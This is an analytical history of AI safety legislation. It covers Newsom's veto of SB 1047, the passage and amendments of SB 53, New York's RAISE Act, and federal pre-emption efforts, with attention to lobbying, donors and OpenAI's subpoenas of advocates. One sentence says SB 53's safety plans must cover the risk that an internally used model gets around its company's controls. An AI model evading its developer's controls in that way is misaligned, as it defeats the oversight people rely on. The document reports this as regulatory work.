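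In late August, Wiener said he had weakened the bill largely to improve its chances with legislators and the governor, according to KQED's *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom's Desk as 'Ill-Informed'*. After the veto, he said the governor's office had not engaged with his while the bill was moving through the two houses, KQED's *California Blinks* reported. Newsom generally does not comment on pending bills, so his silence was not a sign of bad faith. But it meant Wiener made concessions without being told which changes would satisfy the governor, whereas Anthropic had set out the changes it wanted in a letter.

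### From May to September

Newsom did give some public hints. In May 2024, the month the Senate passed the bill, he warned against overregulating AI.

Opponents began appealing to the governor before the Assembly had voted. On 15 August Zoe Lofgren and seven other California Democrats in Congress (Ro Khanna, Anna Eshoo, Lou Correa, Nanette Barragán, Scott Peters, Ami Bera and Tony Cárdenas) asked him to veto the bill. They admitted it was "somewhat unusual" for them to comment on state legislation, according to Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill*. Their main objections, quoted in Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024), were that methods for measuring and reducing AI risks were "still in their infancy" and that the bill dwelt on extreme scenarios while largely ignoring present harms such as deepfakes and misinformation.

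Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, one of the bill's sponsors, replied to the members in *Setting the Record Straight*. The members had claimed that developers would have to follow testing guidance from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that did not yet exist. Gandhi answered that NIST had issued guidance in July and that the bill did not require anyone to follow it. The members had also warned that companies might incorporate elsewhere. Gandhi pointed out that this would not exempt them, because the bill applied to any developer doing business in California. A company could still have withheld a model from the state, but it would have given up customers in one of the world's largest economies.

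Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, represented San Francisco and was close to Newsom. Within days of the letter, she called the bill "well-intentioned but ill-informed" (Silicon Republic, *Nancy Pelosi latest to oppose California AI safety bill*, 2024). Wiener was expected to run for her seat when she retired, possibly against her daughter, and many people saw her statement as an attempt to undercut him (White and Korte, Politico, *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort*, 2024). Pelosi told KQED that her position had "nothing to do with elections". London Breed, the mayor of San Francisco and a longtime ally of Wiener, also opposed the bill, so family interest was not the only reason a Democrat might oppose it. Pelosi's and Lofgren's opposition made a veto easier for Newsom to defend within his own party.

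The California Chamber of Commerce (2024) and its coalition formally asked Newsom for a veto on 6 September. They objected that the bill required "unrealistic guarantees" and imposed liability regardless of fault. On 17 September Newsom spoke at Dreamforce, Salesforce's conference in San Francisco. He said he was worried about a "chilling effect" on AI development and was weighing which risks were demonstrable and which hypothetical, according to Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He's Concerned About 'Chilling Effect' of AI Bill* (2024). He described some of the other AI bills on his desk as "more surgical" and signed several anti-deepfake bills on stage.

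Governor Gavin Newsom had listened backstage as two leaders in the field argued over whether he should sign SB 1047. He told the Los Angeles Times, in *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024), that with a bill like this "it depends on who the last person on the call was". He may have been half joking, but a last call could more plausibly sway one governor than a vote by 120 legislators. He vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, the day before his deadline.

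### The veto message

Newsom (2024) agreed with the bill's supporters that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting and that developers must adopt safety protocols. He also thought a California-only law might well be justified, especially if Congress did nothing, whereas OpenAI and Lofgren wanted to leave the matter to the federal government. He did not mention open-source models, start-ups or prison, the subjects opponents had campaigned on hardest, but gave four other objections.

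Newsom first questioned whether the state should decide which models to regulate by their cost and the computing power used to train them. Both are rough measures of danger. A model trained on chemistry papers may be more dangerous than one of the same size trained on novels, and better training methods can give a cheap model abilities that only an expensive one had a few years earlier. Only a new law could have lowered the bill's cost threshold, so a model that cost less would have stayed exempt however capable it was.

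Supporters could answer that the thresholds only determined who had to test. The tests were meant to measure the risk, and the state cannot sort models by danger before someone has examined them. A size threshold also spares small companies the cost of finding out whether the law applies to them.

Newsom's second objection was that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the largest ones, or more so, and that a law covering only the largest could give the public "a false sense of security". Suppose a company spent $5 million on a protein-design model that turned out to be useful for making a toxin. SB 1047 would have required nothing of that company, while people might have assumed that the state was dealing with the risk.

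Astral Codex Ten doubted that anyone sincerely held this view, since opponents had demanded assurances that the bill would leave small models alone, and supporters had gladly given them. Newsom may have been sincere, but a gap in one law is usually a reason to pass a second one. The gap would justify a veto only if signing the bill made a second law harder to pass, and Newsom did not argue that it would. Transformer added that a broader bill would have had even less chance of becoming law. Newsom also weakened the objection in 2025 by signing SB 53, which the California Governor's Office (2025) presented as putting guardrails on frontier model development.

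Newsom's third objection was that the bill ignored where and how people used a model. He wrote that it did not consider whether a system was deployed in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. Andrew Ng, the Google Brain co-founder who opposed the bill, had made the same case to KQED, saying that the law should address harmful applications instead of the technology. Under SB 1047, a developer would have had the same duties whether its model summarised emails or ran a water plant, although a failure at the plant would do more damage.

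This argument is good for ordinary errors and discrimination but much weaker for the harms SB 1047 covered, because someone who wants help making a biological weapon can ask a general-purpose chatbot. Astral Codex Ten imagined Meta releasing a model that al-Qaeda then fine-tuned for terrorism. A law that regulated only use would rely on al-Qaeda to comply. Newsom's remark about basic functions was also misleading. The bill required developers to guard against critical harms and set no standard for how well or safely a model summarised emails. Wiener told KQED that California tends to deal with separate problems in separate bills. AB 2930, the discrimination bill that would have regulated some high-risk uses, never reached the governor because its author withdrew it.

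Newsom's last objection, that regulation must rest on "empirical evidence and science", was the most serious. Lofgren and Eshoo, Democrats on the House Science Committee, had developed it more fully in their letter of 19 August to the Assembly's Speaker, copied to Newsom. They called the standards, benchmarks and evaluations that the bill depended on "significantly underdeveloped". If the tests are unreliable, a developer may release a dangerous model or withhold a harmless one, and an auditor may be unable to tell which has happened. They preferred federal controls on the physical tools needed to make weapons. These controls would work regardless of which model an attacker used, but they would do nothing against cyberattacks.

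Gandhi replied that society does not usually wait for perfect information before reducing a risk. Kohler and Klaus (2024) noted in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance* that without SB 1047, each company would have to guess what precautions a court might later require. They thought independent audits could help standards develop, whereas critics feared audits would fix standards too early.

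The supporters' reply defends the bill's provisions on testing, audits and incident reports better than its ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Those provisions would have produced the evidence that Newsom said was missing, but the ban would have required companies to make expensive decisions using tests that both sides knew were immature.

Newsom wanted an "empirical trajectory analysis", a study of how quickly AI abilities and their risks were growing, and he asked a group of academics to help produce one. Waiting a year for such a study would do little harm if dangerous models were a decade away, but far more if Anthropic was right that serious misuse might be possible in one to three years. Newsom did not give his own estimate.

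### Lobbyists, donors and a possible presidential campaign

Both sides lobbied the governor's office heavily in September, KQED reported. Supporters had Hollywood stars and AI researchers, but opponents had older connections to Newsom. Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) had hired the lobbyist Jason Kinney, according to Transformer. Capitol Weekly's *No. 30 Jason Kinney* describes him as a friend of Newsom's for decades and a partner at Axiom Advisors, one of the state's highest-earning lobbying firms. KQED's *As the Revolving Door Turns, a Capitol Fixer Is Poised to Ascend* reports that he was a key member of Newsom's transition team after the 2018 election. None of these accounts reports a conversation between Kinney and Newsom about SB 1047.

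Transformer wrote that the investor Ron Conway reportedly lobbied hard against SB 1047. The Los Angeles Times found that Conway was one of more than half a dozen technology executives and investors who each gave over $100,000 to Newsom's campaign against the 2021 recall attempt. Astral Codex Ten puts Conway's donation at $200,000. He gave it three years before the bill existed, so it cannot have been a payment for the veto, but a governor is likely to take calls from a donor who helped him stay in office.

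Conway's motive is unclear. He had backed both Wiener and Newsom, and he held stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic, which disagreed about the bill. Even Astral Codex Ten, which suggested that Newsom was returning a favour, could not fully explain why Conway cared so much.

The evidence on Reid Hoffman, a major Democratic donor and co-founder of LinkedIn, is thinner. Astral Codex Ten lists him among the bill's influential opponents, and White and Korte report that he praised Newsom's "leadership" after the veto. Google, OpenAI and Marc Andreessen also thanked the governor. People usually thank an official for a decision they wanted, so these statements don't show what any of them said to Newsom beforehand.

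Accounts that attribute the veto to Newsom's national ambitions rest on inference. Catie Stewart, a political consultant who had worked for Wiener, told White and Korte that angering technology donors was "a scary thing" for anyone considering a presidential campaign in the next four to eight years. That would give Newsom a motive, but Stewart did not claim to know that he acted on it. Ambition could also have led him to sign the bill, since it was popular in most polls and voters might blame him for a later disaster. The political scientist Thad Kousser suggested a less cynical explanation to KQED, which was that politicians who could not judge the technical claims had heard many people in the industry call the bill dangerous and might have thought a veto was safer.

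None of these accounts, even those most hostile to Newsom, shows that he agreed to veto SB 1047 in return for money, support or anything else.

Newsom openly gave another reason to listen to the industry when he said at Dreamforce, "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that." California relies heavily on income tax from wealthy residents, and the investor Kim-Mai Cutler told White and Korte that the technology industry causes the biggest swings in that revenue. Any governor who has to balance the budget will worry about this, even if nobody lobbies him. That worry gives technology companies influence that they don't have to organise or pay for, and that supporters of AI safety could not match. However, tax revenue pays for schools and health care, so a governor who protects it is also serving a diffuse interest.

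The governor was friendly to the industry but did not always side with it. In the same session he signed a law restricting "addictive feeds" for children, over the objections of the Chamber of Progress and NetChoice, two of the trade groups that opposed SB 1047. He also vetoed, for the second year running, a bill to require human operators in driverless trucks, despite support from the powerful Teamsters union, whose truck drivers' jobs were at stake.

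### How unusual the veto was

Newsom vetoed 183 bills that season, or 18% of those that reached him, according to CalMatters figures in KTVU's *Gov. Newsom vetoed these California bills*. The total of 189 for 2024 probably includes a few vetoes from earlier in the year. His veto rate was about 15% in 2023 and under 8% in 2021. Vetoes were fairly common, and many had nothing to do with technology. For example, he rejected warning labels for gas stoves and a bill requiring high schools to provide condoms.

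A governor's overall veto rate is a poor guide to any particular bill, because most bills face little opposition. Suppose 900 of 1,000 bills are uncontroversial. A governor who vetoed 13% of those and 63% of the 100 controversial ones would have an overall rate of 18%, the same as one who vetoed 18% of each kind. Testing whether Newsom gave way to powerful industries unusually often would require comparing bills those industries opposed with similar bills they did not oppose, and the published totals don't separate the two.

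Newsom vetoed at least two other Wiener bills that season. One would have regulated the companies that manage prescription-drug benefits for health plans, and the other would have required new cars to warn drivers who were speeding. Newsom said the car bill would create a patchwork of regulations and risk disrupting federal studies. He could have used much the same argument against SB 1047, but in his message vetoing that bill he defended California's right to act alone.

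Newsom also emphasised the AI bills he had signed. *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024), from the California Governor's Office, puts the number at 17 over the previous 30 days but lists 18. MultiState's *California's Newsom Signs 18 AI Bills But Vetoes SB 1047* also counts 18. These laws make it hard to argue that he opposed all AI regulation. Some required developers to publish information about their training data and offer tools for detecting AI-generated content.

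But the number of laws is little evidence of his attitude to catastrophic risk. One only defined "artificial intelligence", and another added AI to the topics that school curricula should consider. Several protected people who could identify themselves as victims, such as actors whose voices had been copied. The closest to SB 1047 was SB 896, which told the state's emergency office to assess AI threats to critical infrastructure, including those that could cause mass casualties, but did not require any company to test a model.

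Legislators did not try to override the veto of SB 1047, since the Assembly had passed the bill with less than the two-thirds needed for an override and members were in recess. Wiener also had a reason to avoid a conflict with Newsom, who had promised to work with legislators on the subject in the next session and whose signature any new bill would need. Wiener told White and Korte that if the bill's failure led to "actual, tangible policy" that protected the public, it would be a win in the long run.

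## SB 53, the transparency law of 2025

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked three experts to help California design better rules: Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly opposed the bill; Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment. Exactly a year later, he signed SB 53, a narrower bill by Wiener that drew on their advice.

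### The expert group's report

The group published its conclusions on 17 June in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), after receiving more than 60 comments on a draft. The draft's reviewers included Yoshua Bengio, who had endorsed SB 1047, and Ion Stoica, who had opposed it. The group did not endorse any bill. Its motto was "trust but verify", meaning that the state should draw on what developers know about their own models but let outsiders check their claims.

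The group based part of its case on ExxonMobil, whose researchers predicted global warming fairly accurately while the company told the public that the science was uncertain. The group argued that outside assessment might have given governments that evidence sooner. It added that it did not mean to accuse AI companies of the same motives. It also reported that the evidence of danger had grown since the veto. OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of expert virologists in one test, and Anthropic had added safeguards to a new model because it could not rule out that they were needed.

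The experts wanted developers to publish more about their safety practices, their security and the tests they run before release. Leading developers had scored an average of 31% on an index of openness about how they reduce risks. The experts also wanted independent assessors to examine the models, and legal protection for researchers who do so, since companies' terms of service often forbid such work.

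The group proposed requiring developers to report accidents and letting users report them voluntarily. It advised starting with a short, tightly defined list of harms, because broad criteria in other industries had made useful reports hard to find. It suggested that whistleblower protection might cover reports of dangers even when no law was broken. It was undecided about protecting contractors, since covering them would improve accountability but cost companies more.

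Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* pointed out that the governor's experts had not seriously discussed legal liability. Wiener could therefore follow them closely and still leave out the part of SB 1047 that had alarmed companies most.

### From whistleblowers to safety plans

Wiener had introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025, while the experts were still at work. At first it only protected whistleblowers and revived CalCompute, the proposed public computing cluster. Neither provision had met much resistance in 2024, and the Senate passed the bill 37–0 on 28 May, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

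On 9 July Wiener made SB 53 a much larger bill, announcing the change in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. The new text required the largest developers to publish their safety plans and risk evaluations and to report critical incidents to the attorney general within 15 days. The bill had already passed three Senate committees and the full Senate, so opponents of the new provisions had lost four chances to stop them, whether or not Wiener planned it this way.

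A week later the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection made the bill stricter, as it had done with SB 1047. It added a yearly outside audit of whether each developer was following its own safety plan, starting in 2030 to give an auditing industry time to grow. The committee voted 9–0 for the bill despite objections from technology companies, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025).

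Encode and Economic Security California Action, which had sponsored SB 1047, also sponsored SB 53. The Secure AI Project, another advocacy group, replaced the Center for AI Safety Action Fund as a sponsor. By September the list of supporters had grown to more than 50, according to *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing that month. They included the state's federation of labour unions, the service workers' union SEIU, the University of California and several parents' groups. In April 2024, only two of SB 1047's supporters clearly had a large membership outside the AI world. The committee listed nine opponents of SB 53, four of whom said that amendments could win them over.

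### What the amendments removed

SB 53 went on the Assembly's suspense file on 20 August and came off it with amendments on 29 August. The amendments removed the audits and raised the annual revenue at which a company counted as a large developer from $100 million to $500 million. Wiener amended the bill again on 5 September. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed 13 ways the bill had narrowed since July and said the purpose was "to address opposition concerns".

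The largest change was the loss of the audits. A developer must still describe how it uses outside assessors, but if it uses none, it can comply by saying so. The state has little chance of learning that a company has ignored its plan unless an employee speaks up or something goes badly wrong.

The amendments of 5 September also narrowed the rule on stolen models. The July text would have made companies report any theft of model weights that could endanger safety, but the final text requires a report only if the theft leads to death or injury. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project told the nonprofit San Francisco Public Press that someone with full control of a stolen model can train away its safeguards. If spies stole a model in March and terrorists used it to injure people in October, SB 53 would not require the developer to report the theft until October. The expert group's advice to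 begin with a short list of harms supports leaving out minor incidents, but it is a weak reason to leave out the theft of a frontier model, which is easy to define and unlikely to happen often enough to produce an unmanageable number of reports.

Wiener also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. The fine punishes a company for failing to publish or report something, making false statements or breaking its own safety plan. The San Francisco Public Press calculated that $1 million for an accident that killed 50 people comes to $20,000 a life, but the fine is for those violations, not for the deaths, and victims can still sue under ordinary law. It is more useful to compare the fine with what a company could gain by not complying. For the smallest company that can be fined, $1 million is about eighteen hours' revenue.

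The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, complained that a $1 million penalty was excessive for what might be a paperwork error. They wanted companies to have 60 days to correct a mistake before the state could punish them.

The July bill had protected both employees and contractors who reported dangers. The final version protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. Sunny Gandhi of Encode told the San Francisco Public Press that AI companies had pressed Wiener's team on this point because they feared for their trade secrets and reputations. Encode sponsored the bill, but Gandhi took those fears seriously. The Signals Network, which represents whistleblowers and had supported an early draft, called the change "concerning".

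SB 53 protects some employees who speak up before harm occurs, although the San Francisco Public Press reported that it protects nobody who does so. Under the enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an employee in a safety role may report a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, even if it has not yet caused harm. Other employees keep their existing right to report violations of the law, including violations of SB 53. Contractors, such as outside testers, are not protected, nor are engineers outside safety roles who notice a danger that breaks no rule.

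One amendment made the bill stricter. In July, the bill defined a risk as catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 100 people, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the privacy committee, told Wiener at a hearing that this seemed like a lot of people, and he lowered the threshold to 50.

It is not known who asked for most of these edits. Wiener's spokesman, Erik Mebust, told the San Francisco Public Press that the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics had taken part in discussions. He said Anthropic had given technical assistance and Wiener had talked to TechNet. Wiener said he could not recall many of the details, and his staff said they were "unable to answer" questions about individual changes. The Senate Rules Committee released letters that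 organisations had sent to other committees, but withheld any direct communications with Wiener's office under an exemption in the public records law.

The amendments to SB 53 fit Olson's theory, because they mostly removed or softened duties that would have fallen on a few identifiable companies. But nobody outside the talks can tell which company obtained which change, or whether the governor's office asked for some of them itself. In 2024, by contrast, anyone could compare Anthropic's published requests with the amended text of SB 1047.

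### What the companies wanted

Anthropic was the first major AI developer to endorse SB 53. In a letter that the privacy committee quoted at length, it said the bill would make practices that it and other leading developers already followed legally binding. Anthropic argued that without a law, competition might tempt companies to cut back on safety work and disclosure. This is a sound public-interest argument, but the bill also served Anthropic's own interest because it would require rivals to take on expenses that Anthropic already had.

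On 11 August OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, asked Newsom to treat a developer as complying with California law if it had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI or a safety agreement with a federal agency. According to Transformer, the policy researcher Miles Brundage thought the request disingenuous because OpenAI had never set out what it wanted from federal regulation. Lehane got a small part of what he asked for. The state's Office of Emergency Services may accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on incident reporting, but signing the European code does not exempt a company from anything.

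Google took no public position. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* reported that Meta, which had opposed SB 1047, called SB 53 "a positive step" after Newsom signed it. Neither a16z nor Y Combinator appeared on the privacy committee's list of opponents. Transformer was told that critics were now making their case mostly in Wiener's office, complaining of needless paperwork, exposed trade secrets and a patchwork of state laws. That August, a16z and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a new super PAC, a campaign group that may spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Meta set up its own super PAC in California.

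The California Chamber of Commerce and its two allies argued that the law should depend on how dangerous a model was, regardless of its developer's size. They quoted the expert group, which had cautioned against thresholds based on company size and cited DeepSeek, a small Chinese company with a powerful model. In its 2024 poll, the Chamber had warned voters about fines on small start-ups, but it now objected to a bill that spared them. The Chamber was right about risk, but covering small developers would have given thousands of founders a reason to fight the bill.

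### The votes and the signing

The changes of 5 September were so extensive that the bill went back to the privacy committee, which passed it 12–1 on 11 September. The Assembly approved it the next day, with a final count of 59–7 according to LegiScan. Press reports gave the vote as 57–7 and a Senate analysis gave it as 45–7, probably because Assembly members can add their votes after the roll call if this does not change the result. The Senate accepted the amendments 29–8 on 13 September.

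SB 53, the weaker bill, won almost the same support in the Senate as SB 1047, which had passed there by 30 to 9. It did better in the Assembly, where SB 1047 had received 48 votes. SB 1047 had also passed both houses, but the governor did not sign it.

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. Wiener thanked him for "working with us to refine the legislation". Unlike in 2024, the governor's office had joined the talks early enough to change the text.

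### SB 1047 and SB 53 compared

Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the provisions of SB 1047 that its successor dropped, including the shutdown requirement, the duties before training and the yearly audits. The table compares SB 1047 as it reached Newsom in 2024 with SB 53 as he signed it.

| | SB 1047, final text | SB 53, as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, and costly modifications of them | models trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties fall only on developers with revenue above $500 million |
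| Harms | mass casualties, or $500 million of damage | more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident |
| Duties | safety plan, security and shutdown ability before training; tests before release; no release if an unreasonable risk remains | publish a safety plan and follow it; publish a report with each new model; send the state summaries of risks from internal use |
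| Liability | duty of reasonable care; attorney general could sue for damages | no new duty of care; existing law still applies |
| Audits | every year from 2026 | none |
| Reporting | within 72 hours, including thefts that raised the risk of critical harm | within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; thefts only after death or injury |
| Penalties | up to 10% of the cost of computing, then 30%, but only after harm or an imminent threat | up to $1 million per violation, with no need to show harm |
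| Enforcement | attorney general; a state agency and a nine-member board to write rules | attorney general; a state department may only recommend new definitions |
| Whistleblowers | employees, contractors and advisers | employees in safety roles |

The San Francisco Public Press names five companies that SB 53 covers: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. A frontier model developer with revenue below $500 million must publish basic facts about its model and report critical incidents, but the law sets no fine for failing to do so.

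SB 53 is tougher in one respect than the bill Newsom vetoed. If a large developer's safety plan promises a test by outside biologists and the developer skips it, the state can fine the developer up to $1 million even if nobody is hurt. The final SB 1047 allowed a fine in that case only if there was an imminent threat.

But the company could change the promise first. SB 53 gives a developer 30 days to publish a revised plan and explain the revision, so the company could drop the biologists, release the model and give its reasons up to a month later. Critics would at least have a public record of the change.

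### A real gain, or the industry's preferred text

Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) read the law favourably in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*. (Singer was also a lead writer of the expert group's report.) Companies choose the standards in their safety plans, but the law makes those standards binding, whereas the companies' earlier commitments were voluntary. The plans must also cover models that only a company's own staff use, including the risk that such a model gets around the company's controls.

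Transformer suggested that judges and juries could consult the published plans when deciding what counts as reasonable care in AI development. If most large developers promise a certain test and one skips it before a disaster, the victims' lawyers will have a better case. SB 53 could therefore restore a little of the liability that Wiener left out.

The weakness of this approach is that each company decides how much to promise. A company that promises very little has little to break, and a careful company now has a reason to make its plan vaguer, since it could be fined for breaking any specific promise. A company may also redact its published plan to protect trade secrets. SB 1047 would have let the attorney general see the unredacted plan on request, but SB 53 only requires the company to keep it for five years.

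Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a local campaign group that supported an early draft, told the San Francisco Public Press that SB 53 was "nowhere near good enough" if California never signed another AI safety law. Critics can also argue that the industry got the law it wanted, because SB 53 mostly requires what the leading developers were already doing.

The text is close to what Anthropic had asked for in July 2024, including the 15-day deadline for reporting incidents. It also omits the identity checks on large computing customers that Anthropic had failed to get removed from SB 1047. But it leaves out the shared liability for catastrophes that Anthropic had offered in return, so in that respect it is milder than the company's own proposal.

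The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed SB 53 even after the September amendments, and the California Chamber of Commerce still wanted changes. Many companies would probably have preferred no state law at all, though SB 53 placed very little burden on them.

SB 53 was a real but small gain for the safety coalition. Woodside defended it as "evidence-generating policy", a way to learn what the harms are before writing stricter rules. The legislature wrote into the law that smaller companies' models might need further legislation. But if the purpose was to gather evidence, the amendments did more damage by removing audits and reports of stolen models than by lowering the fines. An auditor could have told the state whether companies were following their published plans.

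### OpenAI's subpoenas

While SB 53 was before the Assembly, OpenAI also subpoenaed documents from some of the bill's supporters. A subpoena is a legal order to hand over documents or testify, and the parties to a lawsuit can send one to outsiders. OpenAI was defending itself in a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who was trying to stop it from becoming a more conventional for-profit company. Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk on that question.

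In October 2025 Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said publicly that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home in August with a subpoena from OpenAI. He said it demanded his private messages about SB 53, including those with legislators and former OpenAI employees, and he accused the company of using its litigation with Elon Musk to intimidate its critics. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had sided with Musk in the case, and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding Encode and whether Musk was involved. Encode said Musk did not fund it.

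OpenAI could reasonably ask whether Musk, a competitor who was suing it, was paying its critics. That concern explains its demand for financial records much better than its demand for messages about a state bill that was not at issue in the lawsuit. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, publicly criticised the subpoenas and acknowledged that he might be risking his career by doing so.

Other nonprofits also received subpoenas, including the Midas Project, a very small watchdog that had registered support for SB 53 as well. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, said insurers then declined to cover the organisation.

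If answering a subpoena cost $75,000 in legal fees, that would be about 3% of what the Center for AI Safety Action Fund spent in 2024, but a quarter of the budget of a watchdog that spends $300,000 a year. OpenAI's own legal bill would be tiny relative to its resources. The recipient could ask a court to narrow the subpoena, but that would also mean paying a lawyer. A diffuse interest depends on the few people willing to act for everyone else, so an opponent can weaken it by imposing legal costs on those people, without changing anyone's mind about AI.

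## New York's RAISE Act, federal pre-emption and the 2026 elections

While California was debating SB 53, New York came close to enacting a law much more like SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed. Assemblymember Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in March 2025, and the legislature passed it in June. The bill would have prohibited large developers from releasing a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The maximum penalties were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, about what SB 1047 would have allowed for a model that cost just over $100 million to train.

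### What Governor Hochul changed

Technology companies lobbied against the bill while Kathy Hochul, New York's Democratic governor, decided whether to sign it. She took nearly all the time the law gave her, and the bill would have died if she had not acted by the end of the year. She first proposed replacing almost the whole text with one modelled on SB 53. Legislators resisted, and the two sides agreed to start from California's text and keep several stricter terms. Hochul signed the original bill on 19 December, on condition that the legislature then amend it as agreed.

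| | RAISE Act, June 2025 | RAISE Act, as agreed with Hochul | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large developers | over $100 million spent on computing | revenue above $500 million | revenue above $500 million |
| Ban on releasing models with an unreasonable risk | yes | no | no |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million |

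The agreed text also copies SB 53's definition of a catastrophe and its narrow rule on reporting stolen model weights.

New York did keep the 72-hour deadline, which was also in SB 1047. Developers must describe their precautions "in detail", whereas SB 53 asks for their "approach", so a vague safety plan is riskier in New York. The agreement also created an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee compliance, receive incident reports and publish an annual report from 2028. The large developers will pay for the office, which may be the most valuable of the stricter terms because its staff will have to read the safety plans even when nobody is campaigning about AI.

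The act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The amending bills were still in committee in February 2026, but the governor's office and legal commentators treated the agreed text as final.

Hochul and Newsom signed similar laws after different processes. Newsom could only accept or reject SB 1047. In New York, a governor can sign a bill in return for a promise to amend it, so Hochul could use the threat of a veto to rewrite the text. Bores and Gounardes got a weaker law six months after the legislature's vote, while Wiener had to start again with a new bill. But in New York the main decisions were made in private talks, after both houses had voted for a stronger bill. It is hard to tell how much the companies' lobbying contributed, since Hochul could reasonably have wanted a law that matched California's anyway.

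SB 53 gave Hochul a ready-made weaker text, so concessions that Wiener had made in Sacramento carried over to New York. But it also made an outright veto harder to defend, because another Democratic governor had signed an AI safety law with Anthropic's endorsement. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the final version of the RAISE Act.

### Why companies prefer one federal rule

Developers rarely build a separate model for each state, so they have to satisfy every state's rules at once. A company that must report an incident within 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California will work to the shorter deadline, which is a small burden. The burden would be much larger if twenty states each defined a frontier model, an incident and a catastrophe differently. Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* (2026) reported the industry's argument that a growing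 patchwork of state rules could slow AI development.

Companies also have a tactical reason to move the question to Washington. A bill's opponents need to win only once within a state, but they have to win in every state that tries to legislate. If companies have a 90% chance of defeating a strong bill in any one state, they have only about a 35% chance of defeating such bills in all ten states that try. One strong law in a state as large as California or New York could change how developers treat their models everywhere. Winning one federal law that overrides the states would remove that risk.

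There is a good case for a national rule apart from the companies' convenience. If California's law in practice governs models used in Ohio, people in Ohio live under rules made by legislators they cannot vote for. OpenAI's 2024 point about federal expertise in weapons risks also supports a national rule. A national law would also apply to developers in states that would never pass their own.

However, these are all arguments for a federal safety law, and the two main attempts at pre-emption in 2025 would have removed or attacked state rules without first creating federal duties to replace them. The complaint that state laws were inconsistent was also weak for frontier safety laws, because California and New York had ended up with the same thresholds for computing power and revenue, and placed most duties only on companies that could easily afford lawyers.

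The complaint is stronger for laws on how ordinary businesses use AI. Colorado passed a law in 2024 against discrimination by high-risk AI systems, postponed it, and then replaced it in May 2026 before it had taken effect. The new law requires companies to tell people when they use AI for decisions on matters such as jobs or housing. An employer that had spent two years preparing for the first law would have had to start again.

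### The moratorium and the executive order

In March 2025 OpenAI proposed that the Trump administration override state AI laws, and Google, Meta, IBM and Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) also pressed for national rules. In May, House Republicans put a ten-year ban on state AI laws into a tax and spending bill. More than 100 nonprofits, elected officials, policy experts and others opposed the ban, and in July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it.

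For once the companies needed a legislature to act, so the veto points worked against them. The ban was also very broad, and would have covered state laws on deepfakes and children's use of chatbots as well as frontier models. This gave many groups that already had staff and members a reason to oppose it together, so AI safety groups did not have to organise them. Breadth had hurt AB 2930, California's AI discrimination bill, in the same way in 2024.

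Some of the 99 senators probably voted against the ban only because it was certain to fail, so the vote does not show that all of them wanted the states to regulate AI. Ted Cruz, who had supported the ban, said in September that the proposal would return.

President Trump then issued an executive order on 11 December 2025 directing the Justice Department to challenge in court state AI laws that conflicted with a "minimally burdensome" national policy. The order also threatened states that had onerous laws with the loss of some federal broadband funding. It exempted child safety laws, which made it harder for opponents to rebuild the coalition that had beaten the moratorium. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order, and in January the Justice Department announced a task force to bring the lawsuits.

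Because an executive order cannot repeal a state law, the federal government has to persuade a court that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with existing federal law. Legal commentators have suggested two constitutional arguments against the RAISE Act: that making companies publish safety plans is compelled speech, and that a patchwork of state rules interferes with interstate commerce.

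As of December 2026, pre-emption is still only a proposal. SB 53 has been in force since 1 January, and Congress has passed no law that overrides it. The White House sent Congress recommendations for national legislation in March. In June Trump set up a voluntary scheme under which developers can give the government access to powerful new models for up to 30 days before a wider release.

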